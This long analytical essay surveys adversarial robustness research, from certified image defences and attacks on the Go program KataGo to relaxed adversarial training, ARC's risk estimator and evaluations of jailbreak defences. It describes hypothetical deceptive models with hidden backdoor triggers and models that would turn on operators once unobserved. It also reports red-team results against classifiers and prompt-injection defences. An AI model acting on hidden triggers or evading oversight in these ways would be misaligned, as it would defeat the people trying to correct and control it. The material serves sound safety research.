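A certified defence includes a proof that no permitted change to a given picture can alter the network's answer. Attackers therefore cannot defeat it with a new attack on that picture using that kind of change.

One method feeds ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input may lie anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53, then twice that input lies between 0.94 and 1.06, and the computer can follow such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change to the picture can make the network classify it as anything else. But the ranges widen as they pass through the layers, often far beyond the values any real input could produce. Developers have to train networks to keep the ranges narrow, and those networks are much less accurate.

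The one such network on RobustBench, from 2020, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the pictures on which the network withstands that attack. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, which few users would accept in exchange for any guarantee.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proposed a method that works with larger networks. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes a vote among the network's answers. If the winning class would get a share p of the votes, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change shorter than

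$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The computer can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% for changes shorter than 0.5. An attacker who shifts every value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 moves it a distance of about 6. The two kinds of limit aren't equivalent, but the certificate clearly doesn't come close to covering the usual attack. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the pictures harder to recognise.

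The larger difficulty for anyone worried about catastrophes is that a certificate needs a precise description of what the attacker may do. Researchers can write "no value changes by more than 8/255" as a formula, but nobody has a comparable formula covering every situation an AI agent might meet.

### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the CIFAR-10 problem remains unsolved only because researchers have used too little computing power. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect training images, it is

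$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays the same. The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90% however large N and D become. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so gaining the remaining 16 points or so would take about a billion times as much computation.

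That forecast extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and assumes that methods don't improve, so the exact figure deserves little trust. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 scaling study, found a similar pattern with different attacks that didn't use gradients. Ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. As in ordinary engineering, a designer can use these results to work out beforehand how much another tenfold increase will improve robustness, but the improvement is usually small.

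Backups don't help much either if the same attack works on several models. On RobustBench, one defence's accuracy under attack fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers included attacks they had built against the network it was based on. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a short list of reasons for concern, predicts that language models will keep sharing weaknesses because there are few internet-sized collections of text to train them on.

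But the study by Bartoldson and colleagues also gives optimists some support. People shown the attacked pictures also scored only about 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted (a "horse" no longer looked like a horse, for example), so 100% is not a sensible target for a classifier. The best network is about 26 points short of a perfect score but only about 16 points short of human performance. The human study was small, and a gap of 16 points is still large, but the benchmark makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is.

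### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go tests whether a system becomes robust by becoming extremely good at its task. Programs such as KataGo play far better than any human. They learn by playing against themselves, so they face a strong opponent throughout training. Losing is easy to define, and an attacker may make only legal moves.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well in general. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. The attacker still won most games when KataGo could search up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method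 and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 91% of its games against the improved program. They also tried nine rounds of alternately training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, but a new attacker still won 81% of its games. They then built a Go program on a different type of network, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games.

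Some of the defences did stop the attacks they had trained on, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, so perhaps KataGo has one stubborn blind spot rather than many. But KataGo had this weakness despite being far better than humans on average, and the developers failed to remove it even though they knew exactly what it was and could generate as many examples of it as they liked.

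### Carlini's warning

Carlini presented this history to alignment researchers as a warning about their own future. His field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem, despite enormous advantages. Everyone agreed on what counted as success. For example, a model should still classify an altered picture of a cat as a cat. Researchers could use gradient descent to search for failures automatically, and Carlini could usually tell within two days whether a defence worked. Even so, researchers still published defences that someone could break by changing one character.

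Alignment researchers have none of these advantages. Carlini said he didn't know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even with such a function, the usual methods would not work directly, because an attacker would have to search through words, which do not change smoothly as pixel values do. He expected that papers would claim robustness without defining it and that nobody would be able to check those claims.

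He therefore advised researchers not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial example problem because, he said, "you're going to lose." Researchers could solve such a problem only by also solving adversarial examples.

The number of papers is weak evidence by itself. Most of them came from small academic projects, and thousands of small projects may achieve less than one large, persistent effort. The ImageNet record of Wang and colleagues came from spending much more on a known method, which is closer to what Christiano's large departments would do. Carlini's argument about testing is stronger. If researchers repeatedly misjudged their defences when testing was easy, they will probably misjudge them more often when it is hard.

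Carlini himself suggested one reply, that his field may have chosen too hard a problem. It assumed an attacker who had full access to the model and could change any pixel. Real attackers often lack the model's weights, and its owner may notice and block them after a few attempts. He also agreed that text might be easier to defend than images. A prompt might contain a thousand words, each from a fixed list of about a hundred thousand, which gives an attacker far less room than the million continuously adjustable numbers in an image. He worried that nobody would know whether a defence for text had worked, but jailbreaks now provide a direct test.

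The reply has some merit, but the threat model also made defence too easy in one respect, because it forbade any change big enough for a person to notice. Few real attackers would accept that restriction. The Go results also weaken the reply, since the attacker made only legal moves and a human could copy its strategy. But the attacker could train against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as it needed, which a careful company might not allow.

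Carlini's advice doesn't rule out Christiano's approach. Christiano's standard of acceptability tolerates ordinary mistakes, and a system can refuse doubtful requests, which a classifier forced to choose between "cat" and "guacamole" can't do. Whether these differences make the problem small enough depends on how the system recognises a catastrophe. If it relies on a neural network, as LeCun's guardrails might, an attacker can search for a catastrophic action that the network labels safe.

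## The proposed way out: searching for descriptions of failure instead of inputs

Christiano accepts that a search over inputs will miss some failures, however many people carry it out. One of his remedies is to let the searchers describe a situation in which the model would do something terrible, instead of having to produce an input that makes it do so. Evan Hubinger worked out this idea in detail in 2019, under the name relaxed adversarial training, while doing research at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. If it works, Carlini's warning might not apply to alignment researchers, because they would be looking for whatever makes a model dangerous instead of every input that could trigger the dangerous behavior.

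### A trigger that nobody can produce

Christiano imagines a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and then behaves badly. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a computer security company set as a public challenge. Nobody was known to have found its factors when Christiano chose the example, but a computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly by multiplying the two numbers.

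Testers could understand this model perfectly and still never make it fail, because they would have to factor RSA-2048 first. Adversarial training can't correct the failure without an input that triggers it. But the model may be in use for years, and somebody might publish the factors in that time. Every copy that encountered them would then misbehave at about the same time.

Security researchers call behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger a backdoor. Usually a person plants it, but the worry here is that a deceptive model might develop one without anyone having planned it. Christiano calls the RSA example silly, and nobody expects a model to adopt that exact rule. He uses it to represent any situation that is easier to recognise than to produce. A model that wanted to misbehave only after deployment would have good reason to look for such situations. It might wait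 for next year's newspapers, which testers would struggle to fake in convincing detail, though they could easily fake tomorrow's date. Or it might wait for an order with a government's digital signature, which it could check with a published key but testers couldn't forge without the secret one.

### Describing the situation

Christiano calls a description of a class of situations a pseudo-input. In the RSA case, it could be "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". The adversary gives this description to an overseer, who estimates how the model would behave on an input that fits it. The overseer has no such input to run, but by looking inside the model may find a part that multiplies numbers from the input, compares the result with RSA-2048 and switches on the bad behaviour if they match. That is enough evidence to penalise the model. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty,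 ideally by removing the rule, and the adversary looks for another description.

Christiano set two conditions on these descriptions. Behaving acceptably on all of them must still be easy enough for a model. If the model behaves unacceptably on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one such description easily.

These conditions are in tension. The adversary needs enough freedom that it doesn't have to search for primes, but with too much it can offer the description "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". No model could pass that test, because the description assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal. Christiano would therefore allow descriptions like "an input that contains X" but not that one.

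He also considered letting the adversary control some of the model's internal computation directly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests something similar, generating internal activations artificially, because a deceptive model could choose to fail only on inputs that trainers would find hard to create. Researchers have since tried this, and a later section covers the results. The danger is again that the adversary has too much freedom. For example, a model that helps a bank catch fraud has to predict what a fraudster would do next. If the adversary amplifies the computation behind those predictions until it dominates, the model may start to behave like a fraudster, even though no real input would have that effect. Training the model not to do this would then damage its useful ability to predict fraud.

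The certified image classifiers described earlier show how much this can reduce accuracy. Feeding ranges of values through a network in effect lets an adversary choose any value in each range, including combinations that no real picture could produce. The extra freedom makes the worst case easy to calculate, as Christiano wants for his adversary, but it also helps explain why those networks are so inaccurate.

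Christiano reasonably argues that an unfairly strict test is acceptable, because a model can pass even that test if avoiding catastrophe is as easy as he hopes. But that hope is no better established here.

### Weighting each description by its probability

Hubinger thought it might be awkward to draw up a list of permitted descriptions. He preferred to allow almost any description and count each one according to how likely it is to come true:

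$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on a deployment input. On the right, α is a description, P(α) is the probability that a deployment input fits it, and the last term is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on an input that fits. The adversary looks for the α that makes the product largest, and training uses the result as a penalty.

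Suppose one input in ten thousand fits the adversary's description, so that P(α) is 0.0001, and the overseer thinks the model would misbehave on half of those inputs. The product is 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or about 50 failures in a million uses. A service that handles a billion requests a day would have 50,000 failures a day. If such inputs remained just as common, training would have to reduce the estimated chance of misbehavior on them from one half to one in a million to reach the ten nines that Christiano hoped for.

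The weighting handles the description that Christiano wanted to forbid. If the model is good, almost no input would make it want to kill everyone, so P(α) and the penalty are both close to zero. The weighting also handles some odd cases. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and a model might misbehave only when it sees a text whose 512-bit hash is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so the adversary can't show that the trigger is possible. Developers can safely ignore this trigger, because the chance that a given text has this hash is about one in 2⁵¹².

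The formula can also understate the danger. Each product is the probability that an input fits the description and makes the model misbehave, so it can't exceed the total probability that the model misbehaves. If a model has twenty unrelated triggers, each causing 50 failures in a million uses, a description of any one trigger gives an estimate of 50 per million when the true figure is 1,000. The estimate is exact only if the best description covers every failure.

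The description "any input whatsoever" covers every failure but doesn't help the overseer. Its P(α) is 1, so the other term is just the probability that the overseer was trying to work out. Either the adversary has to find out what would make the model fail and put that into the description, or the overseer has to discover it. Hubinger acknowledged that this work has to happen somewhere.

One of Hubinger's readers pointed out a problem with P(α). The situations a model meets after deployment depend partly on the model, and so on the training that the estimate guides. If training removes a failure because the adversary expects a certain situation, that situation may become less likely. The adversary would then stop proposing it, and the failure might return. The reader suggested asking instead what would happen if training stopped immediately. That seems sensible, although the overseer would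 have to predict the effects of releasing a model that nobody intends to release.

### Who judges the model

All of this relies on an overseer who can judge, from a description and a network, how likely the network is to do something terrible. Hubinger gives this job, and the adversary's, to an amplified version of the model. In the simplest case, the amplified version is a person who can ask the model questions during training.

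The overseer needs to be stronger than the model because it has to anticipate any trigger the model might use. Hubinger thought this might be manageable. A condition the model knows nothing about and can't test for presumably doesn't affect its behaviour, so the overseer can ignore it. And since the overseer has the model's help, it should know about every condition the model does.

But knowing that RSA-2048 exists is much easier than knowing that certain weights check for its factors. A model may be no better at reading its own weights than people are at inspecting their own neurons. Hubinger concluded that the overseer would have to know more about the model than the model knows about itself. The scheme therefore needs interpretability, and he thought it had little chance of working without good enough interpretability tools.

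He divided what remained into two problems. One, the recursion problem, is that the overseer is partly made from the model it oversees. If the model is deceptive, the help it gives the overseer may be deceptive too.

Hubinger proposes overseeing a new model with an older version that developers already trust. Let r be the smallest number of training steps after which a new model could fool an overseer built from the old one. If r is 1,024, the old overseer can safely examine the next 1,023 versions. It can check the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on, so it takes about ten checks to find the step at which bad behaviour appeared. The developers then go back to just before that step and retrain differently. Every version that passes can help to oversee later ones, so the method only has to work for models that training reaches, not for every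 possible model.

This is ingenious, but developers would have to know roughly how large r is. If the model suddenly became much better at deception, the old overseer might approve a bad version, which would then help judge its successors, possibly without anyone noticing. The binary search also assumes that bad behaviour persists once it appears, so it could miss a fault that comes and goes.

The oversight problem is whether even a trustworthy overseer could do the job. Let ε be the highest probability of unacceptable behaviour that developers are willing to accept. Hubinger lists four requirements:

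1. If the overseer thinks the probability is below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's real probability is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident is below ε.

To estimate the probability correctly, the overseer needs a clear idea of what counts as unacceptable and what the model will encounter in deployment. The overseer's knowledge of deployment comes partly from the model, so the model may have to learn exactly how deployment differs from training, which is the information most useful to a deceptive model.

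Catching a bad model may be easier than it sounds, because the overseer can be suspicious by default. The adversary only has to suggest a plausible failure that the overseer can't rule out, not prove that the model will misbehave. But the same suspicion makes it very hard for a good model to pass. A good model has to be so easy to read that the overseer becomes almost certain it is safe, which Hubinger considered the most critical requirement. If ε is one in ten billion, the overseer's doubts about its own tools may outweigh anything it learns about the model. An overseer who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the tools have missed a hidden plan will rarely be able to approve anything.

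Hubinger sketched two ways of making models easier to read. Developers might build a model with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its planning and its goals, and then check the goals. Or they might train a model that only makes predictions and has no goals, and let a person use its predictions to decide what to do. It isn't clear that either kind of model could compete with models trained without such restrictions. According to the reader who raised the problem with P(α), Hubinger came to prefer a version in which developers skip the descriptions and inspect the model directly for some safe property. One candidate is myopia, which roughly means optimizing only for the immediate task.

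### Whether a dangerous plan must show during training

Nobody could study a large network closely enough to predict its behaviour in every situation. In 2018 Christiano argued that this might not be necessary for dealing with malign failures.

Training improves only the parts of a network that affect what it does on the training data, so a part that never does anything there has no chance to become intelligent. A malign failure requires competence, so it has to use machinery that was already running during training and that behaves differently when conditions change. The overseer can therefore watch the model work on real training data, without having to analyse it in the abstract. In the RSA case, the model never misbehaves in training, but it has to keep checking for the factors, and an overseer could see it doing so.

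Christiano illustrated this with a story about aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After several generations the humans solve whatever they are given, and tests of their behaviour suggest that they always will. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. The humans have this thought while they solve the problems, although it never shows in their answers.

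Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that looking inside models could make them safer but couldn't provide a guarantee, because nobody can be sure that interpretability tools will show every way a model might fail, or show it in a form that people understand. He also thought Christiano was assuming that AI systems don't generalise well beyond their training data. Christiano denied this. He said a model might be just as capable in new situations, but whatever makes it capable must have done something useful in training, because nothing else would have made it intelligent. Shah accepted this.

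Shah was right to drop that objection, but his point about guarantees is harder to answer. Christiano's argument narrows down where an overseer has to look, but it doesn't make a dangerous plan easy to recognise. The RSA check would stand out because an honest model has no reason to keep multiplying numbers and comparing the results with a famous puzzle. But most of the machinery a malign model would need also has innocent uses. For example, a model that works out what its user wants to hear can use the same ability to reassure a suspicious operator. An overseer who watches the model only on training data may only see it use that ability to provide good customer service.

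One critic asked Christiano about a model that spends 99% of its thinking on behaving exactly as a safe model would, and 1% on working out whether and how to turn against its operators. That 1% runs during training, as Christiano's argument predicts. But the critic believed it could be hidden in so many ways that finding it would require a complete understanding of the network, and that present methods couldn't provide one.

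A model might also have no plan yet for an overseer to find. Hubinger discusses models that seem aligned only because they haven't thought for long enough or don't yet know some important fact. For example, an office assistant might behave well because it believes somebody is always watching, having never noticed that nobody reads its logs at weekends. When it discovers the truth, it might reason its way to something terrible, using abilities it used every day in training for harmless purposes. An overseer would have to predict a conclusion that the model hasn't yet reached. This seems to be the most serious gap in Christiano's argument, since developers expect AI agents to keep learning new facts while they work.

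The argument also does nothing for benign failures, as Christiano made clear, because they may involve no hidden purpose for an overseer to detect.

### What happens when training uses the inspection

When the overseer finds a failure, relaxed adversarial training penalises the model and carries on. Christiano warned that this might eventually make matters worse, because many rounds of training might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't.

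For example, suppose ten of every hundred models that a company trains have a dangerous plan, and its tools detect nine of the ten. If the company discards those nine, one of the remaining 91 models is dangerous. Suppose it instead trains the nine until its tools find nothing wrong, and that this cures six of them but only makes the plans of the other three harder to detect. All hundred models then pass inspection, which gives the company better results to show its customers, but four of the models are dangerous instead of one.

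Christiano advised developers to train on what they find only if they have a great deal of faith in their methods. If they are at all unsure and their tools reveal even one potentially catastrophic failure, they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project. This is good advice, but a company that follows it is no longer using relaxed adversarial training to repair models. It is using the search to detect failures, and it still needs another way to produce a safe model.

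*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar point about judges in general. When bad behaviour seems to disappear after training against a judge, the model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge cannot detect. The paper suggests that developers may therefore want to keep some interpretability tools out of training and use them only to check the finished model.

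With relaxed adversarial training, developers would face a hard choice about when to use their best tools. The overseer needs them during training because it has to read the model better than the model can read itself, but any tool used in training is less useful in the final inspection. Developers could keep two sets of tools, but this only helps if a model that has learned to evade one set can't also evade the other.

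FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* explains that a helper system is more likely to be exploited if the main system is trained directly on its judgements than if the helper only inspects a system trained for something else. Relaxed adversarial training exposes the overseer in this way, because the overseer's estimate is part of what the model is trained on. If that estimate comes from a neural network with weaknesses like those of image classifiers, training may unintentionally find them, which would move the adversarial example problem from the model to its overseer.

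### Estimating the risk without a single failure

An overseer could also fail because the finished network is impossible to read. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does when run. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, even an overseer with excellent tools might not find a rule about RSA-2048.

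A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, describes a plan, which he presents as his own view and not the organisation's, to get round this by monitoring the network while it learns. Each time training adds structure to the weights, ARC's tools would record it and pass it to a mathematical estimator. The estimator would calculate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and training would reduce that probability. As in Hubinger's scheme, nobody has to produce an input on which the model fails.

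Watching all of training might also keep the overseer's knowledge from falling behind the model's. Suppose a model learns that a new refrigerant would destroy the ozone layer. Since the estimator receives each fact as the model learns it, a plan that relies on the refrigerant should raise the estimate even though no human knows of the danger.

The researcher requires the estimator never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what it has seen. He illustrates this with whole numbers. A number scores +1 if it has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd, and the task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. If a thousand random numbers include 520 with a score of +1 and 480 with −1, ordinary sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. The researcher's kind of estimator starts by presuming that scores are independent and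 equally likely to be +1 or −1. The thousand known scores then provide no evidence about the rest, so it divides the same 40 by a billion and gets almost exactly zero.

Deceptive models are a good reason to design the estimator this way. If a deceptive model has behaved well on a thousand inputs, sampling suggests that it will probably behave well on the next one. The estimator would not predict this until it had derived an explanation for the good behavior from the model's structure.

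ARC's results so far are a long way from this goal. For one simple type of network, its researchers can estimate the average output from the weights more efficiently than by running the network on random samples. This result holds on average over networks with random weights, for inputs drawn from a simple bell-shaped distribution. A trained network is dangerous because its weights are not random, and ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure. The researcher says that finding good small examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

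The plan also needs an exact mathematical function that scores a model's behavior, to define what the estimator should count as a catastrophe. ARC has recently spent very little time on this. Carlini said he couldn't write such a function even for whether a model is explaining how to build a bomb, and searching for descriptions instead of inputs doesn't make the function easier to write.

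## Whether effort has bought reliability against jailbreaks

Relaxed adversarial training and ARC's estimator are still proposals, but work on jailbreaks already provides a test of the optimists' claim. AI companies have spent years trying to stop jailbreaks, and outsiders have kept attacking their defenses. If preventing catastrophe is ordinary engineering, this effort should have reduced failures by a predictable amount.

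### Three measures of a defence

Some people say defences against jailbreaks have improved enormously, and others say experts can still break every model. Both can be right, because they use different measures. The success rate is the share of attack attempts that work. The effort to first success is the time or money an attacker spends before any attempt works. Existence is whether any attack works at all.

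Suppose each attempt costs c and has a probability p of succeeding, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The success rate is then p, the average cost of a first success is c/p, and the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a company's work lowers the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the average cost of a first success rises from $100 to $10,000, at ten cents an attempt. But if attackers around the world make a million attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is still over 99.99%.

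Real attackers should do better than this, because they learn from their failures. They also stop searching once they succeed. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, anyone who copies it may succeed almost every time until the company blocks it. A low success rate among people searching for a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of how often a known one works.

The measure that matters most depends on the harm. For a chatbot that sometimes writes something rude, it is the attack success rate. Making a first successful jailbreak hard to find may be enough to deter a petty criminal. But if one success could kill a great many people, that difficulty helps only if even the most determined attacker can't find one.

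### Why progress became harder to measure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, warned in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that another decade of research might produce no meaningful progress. Like Carlini in his talk, they argue that nobody can define "harmful" text as exactly as a misclassified picture. For example, a model that repeats a dangerous sentence the user has just typed has produced harmful text, but nobody would count that as a discovery.

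Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some judges count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack may also fool both the model and the judge, so that a real success counts as a failure. A defence that used the same judge as a filter, and blocked every answer the judge flagged, would get a perfect score even if the judge missed half of the dangerous answers.

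Attacks are also harder to find automatically. Gradient search works poorly on text, as Carlini expected, and human experts still find better attacks than programs do. A defender therefore can't rely on an automated search to come close to the worst case. Companies also change their models without saying so, which makes tests hard for others to repeat.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame much of the earlier failure on what researchers were trying to achieve. Researchers chased better benchmark scores without evaluating their defences rigorously, and Schwinn and colleagues saw the same thing starting to happen with language models. They express the problem of evaluation as a pair of bounds:

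$$\underline{\delta}(x)\;\le\;\delta^{*}(x)\;\le\;\overline{\delta}(x)$$

Here δ*(x) is the largest change in a model's output that an attacker can cause by changing the input x in any permitted way. A known attack gives the lower bound, because the worst case must be at least that bad. The upper bound requires a certificate, like the proofs for image classifiers. Certifying language models is extremely difficult because the models are so large and language is so complex. In practice, testers have only the lower bound, so they can show that a model is worse than its makers thought but can't prove that it is safe.

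Researchers have also lost a useful check on their own tests. An attacker who may replace an entire picture should always beat an image classifier, so if such an attack failed, researchers knew it was faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, and such a failure could mean either a strong defence or a weak attack.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing for one kind of harm at a time, on models that other researchers can inspect. One benchmark, for instance, counts copyright violations as a security failure, even though some models reproduce copyrighted text without any attack because nobody trained them not to.

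### Published defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for the pessimists. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 recent defences. Some were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party plants in material the model will read, such as an email. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the 12.

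For two of the defences, a standard list of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search designed to break them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also held a contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. Participants broke every scenario in the contest, but the standard list broke none.

The same thing had happened to defences for image classifiers in 2018 and 2020. It is discouraging that researchers repeated the mistake when the earlier failures were well known. But Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and said that they were not trying to find out how hard it was. They assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. In their view, a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of processors is not truly secure. That is a sensible standard for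 cryptography, but such a defence might still stop someone who has only a laptop and an afternoon. They also tested each defence by itself, whereas companies usually combine several.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The optimists' best evidence is a paper from Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It describes a way to protect a language model with two classifiers, one that checks the user's request and another that checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. To train them, developers first write a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and what isn't. It might allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of each kind, which the developers vary by translating them, rewording them and adding known styles of jailbreak. If a new danger arises,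 the developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400. None got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but only because a software error let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier triggered a stop.

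This early version also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computation.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further attacks on this type of system. It defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants found 13 in about 695,000 attempts. Four of these vulnerabilities worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The version they attacked differed in some ways from the one in the earlier contest but had the same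 basic design, so the thousands of hours spent earlier without finding a universal jailbreak did not show that none existed.

Anthropic's team then tried three new designs. An "exchange classifier" reads the request and the answer together, because an answer may look innocent until one sees the question. A two-stage version uses a small, cheap classifier to check everything and sends only suspicious conversations to a better one. The final version, built for everyday use, replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. This takes the activations ψ, numbers that the protected model computes anyway while it writes, and turns them into a probability of harm:

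$$p=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi+b)$$

The weights W and the constant b come from training, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Each calculation takes almost no compute, so the probe can run on every word. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage.

The results from Cunningham and colleagues for all four systems are as follows.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Extra computation (last generation = 100) |
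|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in refusals and extra computation is impressive. The final version refuses only one request in 2,000, and Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to computation. Making image classifiers robust usually involves much larger trade-offs, which fits Christiano's argument about systems that are free to be overcautious.

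The improvement in robustness is less certain because participants found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version were as easy to break as the last generation, they would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

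The two-stage system improved on two of the three measures but not on the third. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was less than half that of the previous generation. The first universal jailbreak was evidently harder to find too, since nobody in the bounty programme found one in 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

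People who attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours found no universal jailbreak, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. However, all three of the other systems had universal jailbreaks, so it would be surprising if this one had none.

Jailbreaking a model may also make it less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the last-generation system using a set of hard science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An amateur trying to make a weapon would be relying on a much less competent assistant. But the difference between the two scores suggests that other attacks could reduce performance less, and Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find some.

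### Expert hours and dollars

Anthropic was testing its own product, so outside measurements are important. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly attacks leading models with the cooperation of the companies that make them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Its experts needed just 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system, and over 7 hours on the other. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, whereas the other system required a new jailbreak. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well, even though one had taken about 40 times as long.

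AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the improvements were mostly confined to biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies (2025) of AISI said that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

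AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into defending them. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Similarly, the Go program KataGo lost to a weak player despite its superhuman skill. These findings support the optimists' belief in hard work, but they undermine the hope that models will become robust simply by becoming more intelligent.

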